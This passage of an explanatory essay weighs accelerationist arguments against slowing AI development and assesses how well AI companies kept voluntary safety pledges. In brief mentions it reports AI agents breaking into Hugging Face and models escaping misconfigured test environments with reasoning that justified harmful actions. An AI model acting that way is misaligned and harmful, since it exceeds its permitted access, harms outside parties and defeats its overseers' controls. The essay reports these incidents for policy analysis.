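The companies' defence that competition keeps them from slowing down also looks weaker than it did in July. They stopped for days or weeks despite competitive pressure, so that pressure cannot excuse a refusal to make urgent repairs. It still plausibly explains why no company has stopped for longer. Amodei hopes to gain a year or two for alignment work, but a company that tried to gain that time alone would probably lose its lead long before the end. No frontier developer has tested how much of that time it could gain by halting the training of its most capable models for several months while its rivals continued.

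## The argument that slowing down costs too much

Slowing down might be wrong even if Amodei and Altman mean what they say and could bring their rivals along. Accelerationists argue that delay means more deaths and less prosperity, that it gives China time to take the lead, and that earlier warnings about AI did not come true.

### Lives lost while waiting

Andreessen made a moral case against slowing down in *The Techno-Optimist Manifesto* (2023), writing that "any deceleration of AI will cost lives" and calling deaths that a blocked AI would have prevented "a form of murder". His argument assumes only that AI will cure people who would otherwise die. Effective accelerationism, an online movement that began in 2022, goes further. Its founders regard the growth of intelligence as good in itself, so they would oppose a slowdown even if it caused no deaths.

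Amodei shares that premise. At the start of his September essay, he predicts that AI could cure most major diseases within five to ten years, and mentions that his father died of a disease that became curable a few years later. He and Andreessen disagree about what a delay would achieve.

The philosopher Nick Bostrom, whose earlier work did much to draw attention to the dangers of AI, has tried to calculate how long a delay is worthwhile. *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (Bostrom, 2026) compares building superintelligence to risky surgery for a condition that will otherwise be fatal. About 170,000 people die every day. Bostrom supposes that people now have an average of 40 years left, and that superintelligence could give everyone the death rate of a healthy 20-year-old, or a life expectancy of about 1,400 years. If launching it has a probability *x* of killing everyone, it still raises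 life expectancy when (1 − *x*) × 1,400 is greater than 40, which is when *x* is below 97%. If superintelligence gave people an average of only 60 more years, the limit would be 33%.

These limits apply to a choice between launching at once and never launching. The 97% figure is therefore little help in judging pacing, which would mean launching somewhat later.

### What a one-year delay would have to achieve

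Suppose that advanced AI will end nearly all deaths if it goes well and kill everyone if it goes badly. At Bostrom's daily rate, about 62 million people die in a year, or 0.75% of a world population of 8.3 billion. Let *p* be the risk of catastrophe without a delay and *q* the risk after one more year of safety work. An average person survives into the age of advanced AI with probability 1 − *p* if there is no delay, and 0.9925 × (1 − *q*) if there is. The delay improves that person's chances when

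*p* − *q* > 0.0076 × (1 − *p*).

| Risk without a delay | Reduction needed (percentage points) | Share of the risk that the year must remove |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | 0.75 | Impossible |
| 1% | 0.75 | 75% |
| 5% | 0.72 | 14% |
| 15% | 0.64 | 4% |
| 50% | 0.38 | Under 1% |

Anyone who puts the risk below about 0.75% should reject the delay, however good the safety work. At 15%, a one-year delay is justified if it removes one twentieth of the risk. Andreessen has called the idea that AI will decide to kill humanity "a profound category error", so he would choose the top row or an even lower risk, while most safety-focused critics would choose a row near the bottom. That difference alone could lead them to opposite conclusions, even if they agreed on the rest of the calculation.

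The assumption about benefits favors the accelerationists. If AI would prevent only one death in ten, a one-year delay would need to remove about 7% of a 1% risk instead of 75%. Bostrom also notes that new medicines need long clinical trials and then time to spread around the world. Where trials are the bottleneck, slowing AI models by a year might delay cures by less than a year. One of his assumptions, however, makes a delay harder to justify. His models use a yearly death rate of one in 40, to match 40 years of remaining life, which would more than triple the reductions in the table. The actual death rate is more appropriate for a single year, but the higher one matters for long delays, during which everyone gets older.

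The same comparison applies to economic losses. Suppose, using invented figures, that a one-year delay would cost the world $2 trillion in output and a catastrophe would destroy $400 trillion. The delay would break even if it lowered the risk of catastrophe by half a percentage point.

Amodei objects to treating AI as a roll of "grim cosmic dice" with a fixed chance of disaster, because the risk depends on what developers and governments do. The calculation allows for this because it depends on the gap between *p* and *q*, which would be zero if companies spent the extra year only waiting. His case therefore depends on his claim that an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk. OpenAI's 11-day pause gives that claim some support, but finding flaws in a sealed test environment is easier than making a model trustworthy.

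### Whether to delay now or later

In Bostrom's more detailed models, it is best to launch immediately when the risk is low and to wait when it is high. The best delay is usually under ten years. It is short when safety work progresses very fast, because the danger soon falls, and when it progresses very slowly, because waiting achieves little. Accelerationists can cite the paper against a permanent halt, but in many of its cases the best delay is longer than the year or two Amodei hopes to gain.

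Bostrom's writing on timing gives accelerationists a better argument. He expects safety research to go fastest once researchers can study the dangerous system directly. In many of his scenarios, developers should therefore move quickly until they have the capability, then pause for some months or a few years before deploying it widely. He sums this up as "swift to harbor, slow to berth". Slowing down earlier would use up time when safety research is least productive. Amodei again answers that today's models are already worth studying. Bostrom's schedule also assumes that a developer can still stop at the last moment, when the prize is nearest and its rivals have most reason to keep going.

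Both the lives calculation and Bostrom's models count only people alive now. In *Astronomical Waste* (2003), Bostrom instead counted everyone who might ever live, and concluded that lowering the risk of human extinction by one percentage point would be worth a delay of more than ten million years. People who give future generations full weight will find almost any delay that reduces this risk worthwhile, but evidence about AI cannot settle how much weight to give them.

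People alive today don't all have the same interests. Bostrom points out that the old, the sick and the poor have more to gain from speed and less to lose, while the young have time to wait for better odds. His comparison of AI development to risky surgery hides this conflict, because a patient can refuse a dangerous operation, but an AI company would impose the risk on everyone, including people who would refuse it.

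In *Full speed ahead*, Häggström classes Bostrom's *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* and an earlier paper by Amodei as arguments for accelerationism, a position he finds "abhorrent" in present circumstances. A reader on the forum LessWrong expected people to quote Bostrom's calculations in support of acceleration, although they assume away most of the moral and practical problems. When Bostrom introduced the paper on the forum, he warned that choosing the best timeline requires other important considerations that he left out.

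### How far ahead of China the United States is

The second argument is that China would not join a slowdown, even if slowing down might make AI safer. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent called keeping the American lead critical, according to People's Daily's *Anthropic CEO's China-targeted AI curbs driven by commercial interests* (2026), and Trump has said that "whoever wins AI wins". Leavy (2026) agrees with Trump in *Anthropic's AI slowdown plan is a gift to China*. The argument depends on the assumptions that leading in AI brings decisive power, that Chinese developers would continue at full speed, and that the American lead is too small to survive a delay.

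Estimates of the US lead over China vary widely. Asia Society's *Misdiagnosing the U.S.–China AI Race* says that the gap between the two countries' best models has shrunk from 12 to 14 months to roughly two or three. Amodei puts it at six to twelve months at most, as a rule. Romero thinks China is too far behind for pacing to endanger the West's dominance, and cites the strength of OpenAI and Anthropic in benchmarks, revenue and mathematics. These judgements are partly based on different measures, and a comparison of published models misses any that a company is holding back, as Anthropic held back Mythos for four months.

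If Chinese developers carry on unaffected, American companies lose a month of their lead for every month they add to their schedule. At half speed, for example, they would lose a three-month lead in six months, having gained three months for safety work. A lead of two or three months is therefore too short for the extra year or two that Amodei wants, and even a twelve-month lead would allow only one year. Chinese progress might also slow a little. American officials and companies accuse Chinese firms of distilling American models, and a company that depends on copying has less to copy when the leader slows down.

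This arithmetic supports the accelerationists only if falling behind is worse than the danger the delay would reduce. Safety-focused critics can use the same numbers to argue that the lead is too short to be a safety margin, and that the United States therefore needs an international agreement. Racing would preserve a lead of a few months without giving anyone time to solve the safety problem. *The Tragedy of Productivity* (2025) adds that a country that wins by hurrying faces the same danger of losing control as any other. But these arguments show only that an agreement would be valuable, and China might not accept one.

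### Slowing down while holding China back

Amodei wants to avoid this problem by widening America's lead. Besides the chip controls and the measures against copying described earlier, he would act against smuggling and restrict Chinese companies' remote use of data centres abroad. In the passage People's Daily quotes, he says he believes this would widen the lead "significantly over the next 3-5 years".

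Anthropic held this view before it called for pacing. In December 2025 its representative Chhabra (2025) told a Senate committee that access to chips and chipmaking tools was the most important controllable factor that could let China close the gap. In May 2026 the company argued that closing loopholes in export controls could secure an American lead through 2028, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic frames AI competition with China as a now or never moment* (2026). ChinAI's *Anthropic’s Dogma on US-China AI Competition* criticises the company for ignoring evidence against its position.

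The controls may also work too slowly for Amodei's purpose. The attack he fears could come within six to twelve months, but he expects the lead to widen over three to five years. For the first year or more, American companies would have to slow down with roughly the lead they have now.

NDTV's *Trump Has Few Good Options To Slow China's Rise As AI Superpower* describes further obstacles. China can respond to tighter controls by restricting exports of rare earths, which American weapons makers need. The data-centre boom in the United States also relies on Chinese components, and Chinese companies can rent advanced chips remotely in Southeast Asia. Trump has kept controls on the most advanced chips but has been willing to sell China some less advanced ones. China has narrowed the gap despite the restrictions, although we don't know how small the gap would be without them.

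Some critics doubt that a lead matters as much as either Trump or Amodei believes. Bauschard (2026), in *The Race to What?*, agrees that the United States cannot simply stop while China continues, but asks how a small advantage in AI models would turn into military domination when manufacturing, energy and alliances also count. He adds that if AI becomes powerful enough to outweigh these factors, it is unclear why anyone should expect the United States to control it. The Asia Society notes that the American monopoly on nuclear weapons lasted only four years. These objections weaken the claim that the winner takes everything, but they don't show that a Chinese lead would be harmless.

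### How China responded

Chinese officials and state media concentrated on the export controls. The commerce ministry called Amodei's essay "further proof that the US is pursuing technological hegemony in AI", according to Stan (2026), in *Beijing calls Amodei’s AI slowdown plan a Cold War script*. The editorial in the state-backed Global Times that accused him of preserving American monopoly called the essay a "Cold War playbook", according to NDTV's *Chinese Media Slams Anthropic CEO's AI Slowdown Call As "Cold War Playbook"*. The editorial also argued that excluding China would increase the risk of losing control of AI. China Daily compared the American companies' plan to "a club whose membership rules have been drafted before the guest list is announced".

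The most substantial criticism came from Xiang Ligang, a technology policy observer, who told the Global Times that Amodei wants China's cooperation in slowing AI but also wants to hold China back. Xiao Qian of Tsinghua University saw a commercial motive, because cheap Chinese open models compete with Anthropic's. State media have their own reasons to oppose export controls, but Xiang's point is still valid, since a government has little reason to join an agreement that would keep it behind.

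Chinese standards and internet regulators have said that AI may go beyond human control and that its development needs monitoring, and China Daily supported a safety dialogue with the United States, according to *Chinese state media counters Anthropic's call to put brakes on AI development* in Tom's Hardware. Axios reported that the two governments agreed to such a dialogue after Trump met Xi Jinping later in September. Still, Hanania asks why a state so willing to suppress possible harms, even in video games, has not already slowed AI research. Beijing may consider the danger less urgent than Amodei does, or it may fear falling behind for the same reasons Washington does.

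### A model of a two-country race

Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026), in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, examine when a pause would serve a country's own interests. The authors work mainly at KU Leuven, a Belgian university, and at the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for a moratorium. In their model, two countries each choose to race towards superintelligence or to pause. A winner that raced has a 15% chance of losing control of its system, with ruinous results for both countries, while a winner that paused has none. Pausing costs speed. Four quantities determine what each country prefers:

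- the capability gap, Δ, meaning the leader's advantage in computing power, research and resources;
- the winner's advantage, *W*, from 0, where losing safely is as good as winning safely, to 1, where the winner takes everything;
- the cost of an uncontrolled system, *C*, on a scale where a safe win is worth 1;
- the uncertainty, σ, about what it would take to build superintelligence.

These values determine which of four situations the countries are in. In "Safe Harmony", a catastrophe would do so much harm that both pause. In "Preemption", the prize outweighs the danger and both race. In "Trust", both would rather pause together but neither wants to pause alone, which is the assurance problem described earlier for two companies. In "Subversion", the leader pauses and the laggard races to overtake it.

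The table applies the preprint's formulas to a winner-takes-all race (*W* = 1) with fairly low uncertainty (σ = 0.1). When both countries make the same choice, the leader wins with probability 1 / (1 + e^(−Δ/σ)). If the leader pauses alone, it loses the equivalent of 0.15 of its capability gap.

| Capability gap Δ | Leader's chance of winning if both race | Its chance if it alone pauses | *C* above which the leader would pause even alone | *C* above which the laggard would join a pause |
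|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 18% | 8.9 | 1.6 |
| 0.1 | 73% | 38% | 4.3 | 2.8 |
| 0.2 | 88% | 62% | 1.4 | 3.6 |
| 0.3 | 95% | 82% | Any cost | 3.9 |

Suppose both countries think losing control would be three times as bad as a safe win would be good, so that *C* is 3. With a gap of 0.1, the laggard would join a pause, but the leader would pause only if the laggard did too, so the countries are in Trust. With a gap of 0.2, the leader would pause even alone, but the laggard would race, so they are in Subversion. A wider lead protects a country that slows down but makes its rival less willing to do the same. Export controls could therefore make Amodei's second step safer for American companies but his third, an agreement with China, harder to reach.

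In The New Indian Express, Aditya Sinha applied the model to Amodei's essay and called the essay "a Subversion document". He argues that Subversion ends when the laggard comes to fear a catastrophe more, and that cutting its chip supply does not achieve this. The formulas support his argument, but they also show why Amodei might want the controls anyway, since a larger gap makes a leader more likely to win even if it pauses. Sinha wanted more in the essay about sharing evidence of incidents with Beijing, which could raise China's estimate of the danger.

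Whether a laggard would join a pause also depends on beliefs about the prize. Trump's slogan amounts to setting *W* at its maximum. If *W* were 0.7, a laggard facing a gap of 0.1 would join once *C* passed 1.7, instead of 2.8. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) warns that officials who find falling behind unacceptable might tolerate a more than 10% risk of losing control.

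The model cannot show which situation the United States and China are in. Its capability gap has no unit of time, so nobody can convert a three-month lead into a value of Δ. The 15% risk is an assumption drawn from a range of expert surveys, and the preprint has not been peer-reviewed. In the model, the countries choose only once, between racing and pausing. Roussel and colleagues suggest adding a third option, in which a country continues development with more attention to safety. That option would be closer to pacing.

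### What failed warnings show

In February 2019 OpenAI, where Amodei was research director, announced GPT-2, a model that could write passable paragraphs. It withheld the full version because people might use it for fake news, impersonation and spam. The company released larger versions in stages and the full one that November, saying it had seen no strong evidence of misuse. Czerniawski argues in The Blaze that GPT-2 now looks primitive, that it "didn't destroy civilization", and that people should demand evidence for new predictions because earlier ones failed.

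OpenAI had warned not about the end of civilisation but about deception and spam, which later models did make easier to produce on a large scale. Its caution looks premature, but the kind of misuse it feared was real. Two researchers from Brown University published their own version of the full model in August 2019 and nothing terrible followed, which favours Czerniawski's reading and means OpenAI cannot claim that withholding the model prevented the harm.

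A false alarm should count more against a forecaster the more confident the warning was. Suppose a reader thinks it equally likely that one in five of a forecaster's alarms comes true or that one in fifty does. A single false alarm lowers the reader's confidence in the one-in-five rate from 50% to 45%, and ten in a row lower it to 12%. The false alarm over GPT-2 alone therefore justifies only a small discount on later warnings, though a long record of false alarms would justify a large one. Even then, an alarm with a one-in-fifty chance of being right deserves attention if the disaster is big enough and the precaution requires little sacrifice.

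Safety advocates also have reason to worry about that record. Bostrom lists false alarms among the ways calls for a pause can backfire. If nobody heeds a warning and no catastrophe occurs, people may ignore the next warning. A pause that comes too early can do similar harm, because the public may conclude it was pointless and refuse another when one is needed.

Unlike the harms in the GPT-2 warning, the incidents of 2026 happened, so a reader does not need to trust Amodei's judgement to accept that OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face. Czerniawski takes the incidents seriously but considers them a reason for better engineering, such as stronger isolation of test environments, rather than an industry-wide slowdown. Anthropic's models, for instance, reached the internet because of misconfigured tests. However, stronger isolation would not correct the models' reckless behaviour or their reasoning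 that tended to justify harmful actions, both of which he acknowledges Anthropic later found.

His view would be more convincing if repairs were clearly keeping up with the models' abilities. OpenAI strengthened its safeguards after July but needed another round of repairs in September. Accelerationists can point out that the second round was quick, but safety-focused critics can still object that it was needed.

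None of these incidents caused damage close to what Amodei fears. His prediction is about what a more capable swarm could do between roughly March and September 2027, so in early December 2026 it was too soon to test. If that period passes without a serious attack, sceptics will have a better precedent than GPT-2, unless the companies can show that their precautions prevented one.

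## Whether companies kept their earlier promises

Safety-focused critics say that AI companies have a poor record of taking the precautions they promise. On this view, companies make safety promises while these are easy to keep, then ignore or withdraw them when keeping them would require a sacrifice. If that is right, the chief executives' endorsements of pacing in September 2026 deserve little trust, even if they were sincere.

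Companies have made enough written promises since 2023 that the claim can be tested. Some companies clearly broke their promises. More often, a promise was too vague to break, or the company rewrote it before it had to act on it.

### The promises made in Washington and Seoul

In July 2023 President Biden's White House announced that seven companies (Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI) had made eight voluntary commitments. Eight more firms, among them Nvidia, IBM and Cohere, joined that September, and Apple followed in July 2024. According to the White House's *Ensuring Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy AI* (2023), the companies promised to:

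1. have their own staff and outside experts try to provoke dangerous behaviour from their models, which is called red-teaming;
2. share information about risks with one another and with governments;
3. protect the weights (trained parameters) of unreleased models from theft;
4. reward outsiders who report flaws;
5. mark AI-generated sound and images so that people can recognise them;
6. publish reports on what their models can do, where they fail and how they performed in safety tests;
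7. study risks to society, such as bias and loss of privacy;
8. develop AI that helps with major problems such as cancer and climate change.

Anyone can check whether a company pays rewards for reported flaws, but it is much harder to check whether it is "protecting children", a phrase from the seventh commitment. The July text also applied only to models more powerful than any then available, including GPT-4, so a company could release a slightly weaker model that the commitments did not cover. There were no penalties for breaking the commitments, and nobody had the job of checking whether companies kept them. The White House called them "only a first step" towards binding obligations.

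At the Bletchley Park summit in November 2023, four leading developers agreed to let the British government test their models before release. By April 2024, three of them had not given that access, according to a Politico report cited in Computer Weekly's *AI Seoul Summit 16 AI firms make voluntary safety commitments*. When Computer Weekly asked whether voluntary promises were enough, the government replied that the agreements it had just reached in Seoul "speak for themselves".

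Sixteen companies made the Seoul commitments in May 2024, and four more joined later. AGORA's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024) reproduces the text. Each company promised to publish a safety framework before the next summit, which took place in France in February 2025. The framework would set thresholds at which the risk from a model became intolerable and explain how the company would stay below them. Each company also promised "not to develop or deploy a model or system at all" if it could not keep the risks below those thresholds.

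That goes further than anything on the White House list, because it could stop a training run. But each company chooses its own thresholds and judges whether a model has crossed them. A company could comply by setting a threshold that no model would reach for years. The signatories also agreed that their approaches "may evolve", provided they published their reasons.

### How companies scored on the White House commitments

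In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) broke the eight promises into 30 yes-or-no indicators, such as whether a company had a programme for detecting insider threats. They scored all 16 companies, giving a point only if a company's own documents, published by the end of 2024, showed that it had done what the indicator described. Two researchers separately judged each of the 480 cases, agreed on 76% of them, and settled the rest in discussion with their co-authors.

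The average score was 53%. OpenAI did best and Apple worst, with 13%.

| Promise | Average of 16 companies | OpenAI | Anthropic | Google | Meta |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Red-teaming | 35% | 100% | 100% | 67% | 67% |
| Sharing information | 53% | 100% | 100% | 75% | 75% |
| Protecting model weights | 23% | 67% | 67% | 33% | 0% |
| Rewarding reports of flaws | 34% | 100% | 100% | 50% | 50% |
| Marking AI-generated content | 92% | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
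| Public reporting | 64% | 71% | 100% | 86% | 71% |
| Research on risks to society | 55% | 75% | 50% | 100% | 75% |
| Helping with major problems | 35% | 67% | 0% | 67% | 67% |
| All 30 indicators | 53% | 83% | 80% | 77% | 67% |

The average for marking AI-generated content includes companies that make no images or sound, which passed automatically. Among the eight companies that do make them, the average was 84%, still the highest for any promise. For model weights, Wang and colleagues give an average of 17% in one place and 23% in another, because they list Palantir, a data-analysis company, once with 0% and once with 100%. Either figure is the lowest for any of the eight promises.

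The results count only what companies published evidence of doing, so the average score of 53% does not show that companies broke half their promises. Only the promise of public reporting required them to publish anything, and a company may have good reason not to describe how it guards its model weights. A company that did 80% of what it promised and published evidence for two thirds of that would also score 53%.

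The scoring was also generous in places. Wang and colleagues gave credit for a constructive step even if the company's other conduct undermined it. Meta, for example, earned the point for protecting children by working with child-safety organisations, although encryption on its platforms prevents anyone from detecting some abuse. All 16 companies earned the point for reporting what their models can do, which they would want to tell customers anyway.

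The study is therefore better evidence that outsiders cannot verify the promises than that companies ignored them. Companies' own accounts do not settle whether they kept the promises either. Salesforce, for example, cited its payments for reported security flaws as proof that it had kept the fourth promise, but did not say whether the payments covered flaws in its AI systems.

### Frameworks after Seoul

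The Seoul promise to publish a framework is easier to judge, because the document either exists or doesn't. According to *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025), eight of the 20 signatories, including all three Chinese ones, had not published a framework by November 2025, nine months after the deadline. This was a clear breach, and none of the eight was penalized for it.

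Stelling, Murray and colleagues at SaferAI, a nonprofit that studies risk management, graded the other twelve in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025). They used 65 weighted criteria that draw on practice in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The median score was about 18%, and a company that combined the best practices of all its peers would have scored 54%. The criteria are SaferAI's and not those of the Seoul text, so a low score doesn't mean that a company broke its word. The more damaging finding is that the commitments are often too vague for a reader to tell whether a company has kept them.

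A good framework is also no use if the company ignores it. *Third-party compliance reviews for frontier AI safety frameworks* (2025) notes that outsiders often cannot tell whether companies follow their frameworks. Anthropic and G42, a technology group from Abu Dhabi, had promised to commission outside reviews of their compliance.

The latest broad assessment is the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), published in July. Seven experts from universities and nonprofits graded nine companies on evidence gathered up to 3 June, before the Hugging Face attack. The evidence covered 37 indicators in six areas, and each company's overall grade is the average of its area grades. Anthropic came first with a C+, OpenAI and Google DeepMind got a C, and Meta got a D+. The Chinese companies Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud got a D−, and xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral failed. In existential safety, which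 covers plans for controlling AI that matches or exceeds human abilities, no company did better than a D+.

The grades measure more than whether companies keep promises, and the institute is not neutral. It organised the 2023 letter calling for a pause and promoted the 2025 statement against superintelligence, and one of its indicators is whether a company endorsed that statement. Mistral, which came last, said the assessment did not suit developers of open models, according to NDTV's *Global AI Firms Lag On Safety Measures, Report Warns*. Only five of the nine companies answered the institute's survey, so a poor grade can partly reflect a failure to respond.

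The reviewers reported that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or abandoned earlier pledges to pause if their models became too dangerous. Anyone can check this without relying on the grades, by comparing old and new versions of their policies. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) took these changes as a sign that the voluntary system was eroding before governments had replaced it. The institute also found that Z.ai and Mistral, which both signed in Seoul, still had no framework.

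### OpenAI's promise of 20% of its compute

On 5 July 2023 OpenAI announced a team called Superalignment, which would look for ways to control AI much smarter than people. *Introducing Superalignment* (2023) said the company was dedicating "20% of the compute we've secured to date over the next four years" to the problem. OpenAI disbanded the team in May 2024, after both of its leaders had resigned.

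For *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power*, Kahn (2024) spoke to six people familiar with the team's work. All six said the team never received anything close to 20%, and that OpenAI's leadership repeatedly refused its requests for more chips. The sources were anonymous, but Jan Leike, one of the team's leaders, said publicly that it had sometimes been "struggling for compute". According to Tech Brew, The New Yorker later put the team's share at 1% to 2%, on the oldest hardware.

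Whether OpenAI broke its promise depends on how the 20% was to be calculated, which one of Kahn's sources said nobody had defined. It might have meant 20% in each of the four years, 5% a year, or 1% a year for three years and the rest in the fourth. When the team closed after about ten months, it should have received roughly 17% under the first reading, 4% under the second and 1% under the third. If the New Yorker's figure refers to the computing power OpenAI had secured by July 2023, the team got far less than the first two readings require, but enough for the third. Under the third reading, nobody could prove a breach until July 2027.

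OpenAI had also promised the compute for work on the alignment problem, not to a particular team, and said it expected "many teams" to contribute, so it could count other alignment research towards the total. Kahn had no figure for that research because the company did not answer his questions. After Leike resigned, Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, wrote that safety work should concentrate on testing the models under development. That might explain why OpenAI lost interest in the team's more theoretical research, but not why the team didn't get enough compute while the promise was in effect.

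The promise should also have become easier to keep, because OpenAI pledged a fifth of the computing power it had secured by July 2023, not a fifth of all future computing power. If its total grew tenfold, the whole commitment would be 2% of the new total. Critics have good grounds for saying that OpenAI gained credit for a large, round number and then treated the team's requests for compute as ordinary budget requests.

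### Safety reports that came late

The sixth White House commitment was to publish reports, including safety test results, "for all new significant model public releases within scope", but it set no deadline. In 2025 three companies released prominent models without a report.

| Model | Release | Safety report | Explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro (Google) | 25 March 2025 | 16 April 2025 | The release was experimental |
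| GPT-4.1 (OpenAI) | 14 April 2025 | None | It was not a frontier model |
| Grok 4 (xAI) | 9 July 2025 | 20 August 2025 | An adviser said xAI had tested for dangerous abilities |

Google's explanation is weak, because the company had called Gemini 2.5 Pro its most intelligent model and let the public use it, and the commitment has no exception for experiments. In an August 2025 open letter organised by the campaign group PauseAI, 60 British parliamentarians accused Google DeepMind of violating the Seoul commitments. Google replied that it was keeping them. It had published a report, and neither text set a deadline for doing so. But the report came three weeks after the model, too late to help anyone decide whether to use it on the first day.

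OpenAI has a better defence, because the White House commitments covered only models that advanced the frontier, and OpenAI already had more capable models than GPT-4.1. But that narrow scope left out a lot, since developers could build products on GPT-4.1 whether or not it counted as a frontier model.

xAI never joined the White House commitments, and the Seoul text asks for transparency about safety measures without requiring a report on each model. Researchers at OpenAI and Anthropic nevertheless criticised xAI for releasing Grok 4 without one. The company did miss a deadline that it had set itself. In February 2025 it published a draft safety framework and said that a revised version would follow within three months, but the revision took six.

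A company that publishes no report may still have run the tests. Google and xAI both published results later, so they had evidently done some testing. But outsiders lost the chance to object before the public had access, which is one of the few ways a voluntary system can influence a release.

### Anthropic's pledge to pause

Anthropic published its Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023. The policy sorted models by level of danger and required specific safeguards at each level. Anthropic said it would "pause the scaling and/or delay the deployment of new models" if their capabilities advanced faster than it could put the safeguards in place. Safety advocates cited the policy as an example for other companies, and it resembles the Seoul promise not to develop a model above a threshold of intolerable risk.

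From October 2024 the pledge had an exception that let Anthropic lower its safeguards if a competitor reached the same danger level without equivalent protection. Version 3.0 of the policy, which took effect on 24 February 2026, went much further. Semafor reported at the time that Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over its competitors. One of the Future of Life Institute's reviewers described the new commitment as mere "consideration" of a pause that depends on what competitors do. The reviewers liked other parts of the new version, including outside reviews of the company's risk reports and of whether it follows its own procedures.

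Anthropic said that a pause by one company could make the world less safe, because the developers with the weakest protections would then set the pace. Jared Kaplan told Time magazine that Anthropic would help nobody by stopping training models while its competitors raced ahead. The company also said that tests of dangerous abilities were less conclusive than it had hoped, and that governments had done less than it expected.

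The reviewer concluded that Anthropic's retreat "has undermined safety frameworks across the board". OpenAI's framework also lets it adjust its requirements in response to competitors, and the reviewers found similar backsliding at Google DeepMind and Meta. These clauses can reinforce one another. If four companies each promised strict safeguards unless a competitor dropped them, and one did, the other three could do the same without breaking any promise.

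Changing a policy is different from violating it. The Seoul text allows changes if a company publishes its reasons, which Anthropic did. Some of those reasons came from experience, and a company that discovers its tests are inconclusive should revise rules that depend on them. But Anthropic could have made the argument about competitors from the start. OpenAI had released GPT-4 six months before Anthropic published the original policy, and the two companies were already competing. A promise to pause alone matters only when competitors keep going, and that is the situation for which Anthropic withdrew its pledge.

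Anthropic could answer that openly withdrawing a pledge is better than keeping it in name and interpreting it leniently. It is also hard to predict a company's conduct from its pledges. In the summer of 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic both paused some of their work, even though both had weakened their promises to pause.

### Self-regulation in the chemical and nuclear industries

In 1984 a gas leak killed thousands of people at and around a pesticide plant in Bhopal, India, owned by a subsidiary of the American company Union Carbide. The chemical industry feared strict new laws, and in 1989 its main American trade association adopted a programme called Responsible Care. Members promised to follow codes of practice on pollution and safety. At first no independent party checked whether they did, and the association did not expel companies that fell short.

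Andrew King and Michael Lenox studied Responsible Care, the chemical industry's voluntary programme, in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (2000). American law requires factories to report their toxic emissions, so they could compare members with other chemical companies from 1987 to 1996. Members improved more slowly than non-members. In *Does Industry Self-Regulation Reduce Pollution?* (2013), Shanti Gamper-Rabindran and Stephen Finger found that members' plants released about 16% more pollution, weighted by toxicity, than non-members' comparable plants.

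King and Lenox's explanation is that a programme without sanctions attracts companies that want the reputation of membership without doing the work. A heavy polluter gains more from that reputation than a clean company does. The same could happen in AI if a careless developer could improve its reputation by signing a public commitment that nobody checks.

American nuclear operators did better. After the partial meltdown at Three Mile Island in 1979, they founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO), and every operator joined. Its inspectors, some of them borrowed from other operators, visit each plant about every two years and grade it. INPO doesn't publish the grades, but Joseph Rees describes in *Hostages of Each Other* (1994) how its president revealed them to the assembled chief executives, so the head of a badly run plant had to face the others. The book's title refers to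 the operators' fear that one more serious accident could shut down the whole industry.

Besides embarrassment, operators faced pressure from their insurer, which took INPO's assessments into account, and from the government's Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which could shut a plant down. The commission's power mattered at the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania, where INPO had criticised management for years with little effect. In 1987 the commission closed the plant after learning that operators had been sleeping on duty, which stopped it from earning money. Only then did INPO put pressure on the company's leadership, and the company's two most senior executives left early in 1988.

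Emergency shutdowns at American reactors became much rarer in the two decades after INPO's founding. But the regulator also grew stricter in those years, and owners had a commercial reason to want reliable plants, so not all of the decline was due to INPO.

AI companies share the nuclear operators' fear to some extent, since one company's disaster could bring strict laws for all of them. But frontier developers compete for the same customers, while most nuclear operators sold electricity in separate territories and lost little by telling one another about their mistakes. A regulator's shutdown order finally forced change at Peach Bottom, but no American regulator could close AI companies for unsafe practices when they made their promises in 2023 and 2024.

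### What the promises may have achieved

Defenders of voluntary commitments rarely claim that they are enough. When the White House announced the first seven signatories, Paul Scharre of the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a think tank, called the promises "a valuable first step" that must lead to binding rules (*Biden-Harris Administration Secures Voluntary Commitments from Leading Artificial Intelligence Companies*, CNAS, 2023). On this view, critics should ask whether the promises helped lead to stronger measures.

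The commitments probably helped to spread safety frameworks. Only Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind had published one before the Seoul summit opened, and by the end of 2025 twelve companies had. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) cites two of the newer ones, from Amazon and the South Korean company Naver. Stelling and colleagues write that lawmakers increasingly build reporting requirements around these documents, as California did in SB 53. A legislature can more easily require a practice that several companies already follow.

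Promises also give critics something to measure companies against. Without the 20% figure, Kahn's sources could only have complained about a research budget. But a precise promise exposes a company to more criticism than a vague one, which might lead companies to promise less. Anthropic, for example, wrote one of the clearest pledges to pause and drew some of the harshest criticism for dropping it, although it also received the best grade in the Index.

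Revising a framework can be useful too. Developers writing one in 2023 could not have anticipated hundreds of agents working together to attack another company, and a developer that stuck to its old tests would miss new dangers. The public can more easily trust a revision based on evidence about the models than one prompted by a competitor's release schedule.

Nobody has shown how the companies would have behaved without the promises. Some of the promised practices already existed, such as red-teaming at OpenAI, which published its results for GPT-4 in March 2023, four months before it promised the White House to do such testing. Wang and colleagues found that members of the Frontier Model Forum averaged 74% and the other companies 41%. The first seven signatories also did better than those that joined later. Wang and colleagues suspect that the early signatories' practices were closer to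 the commitments from the start.

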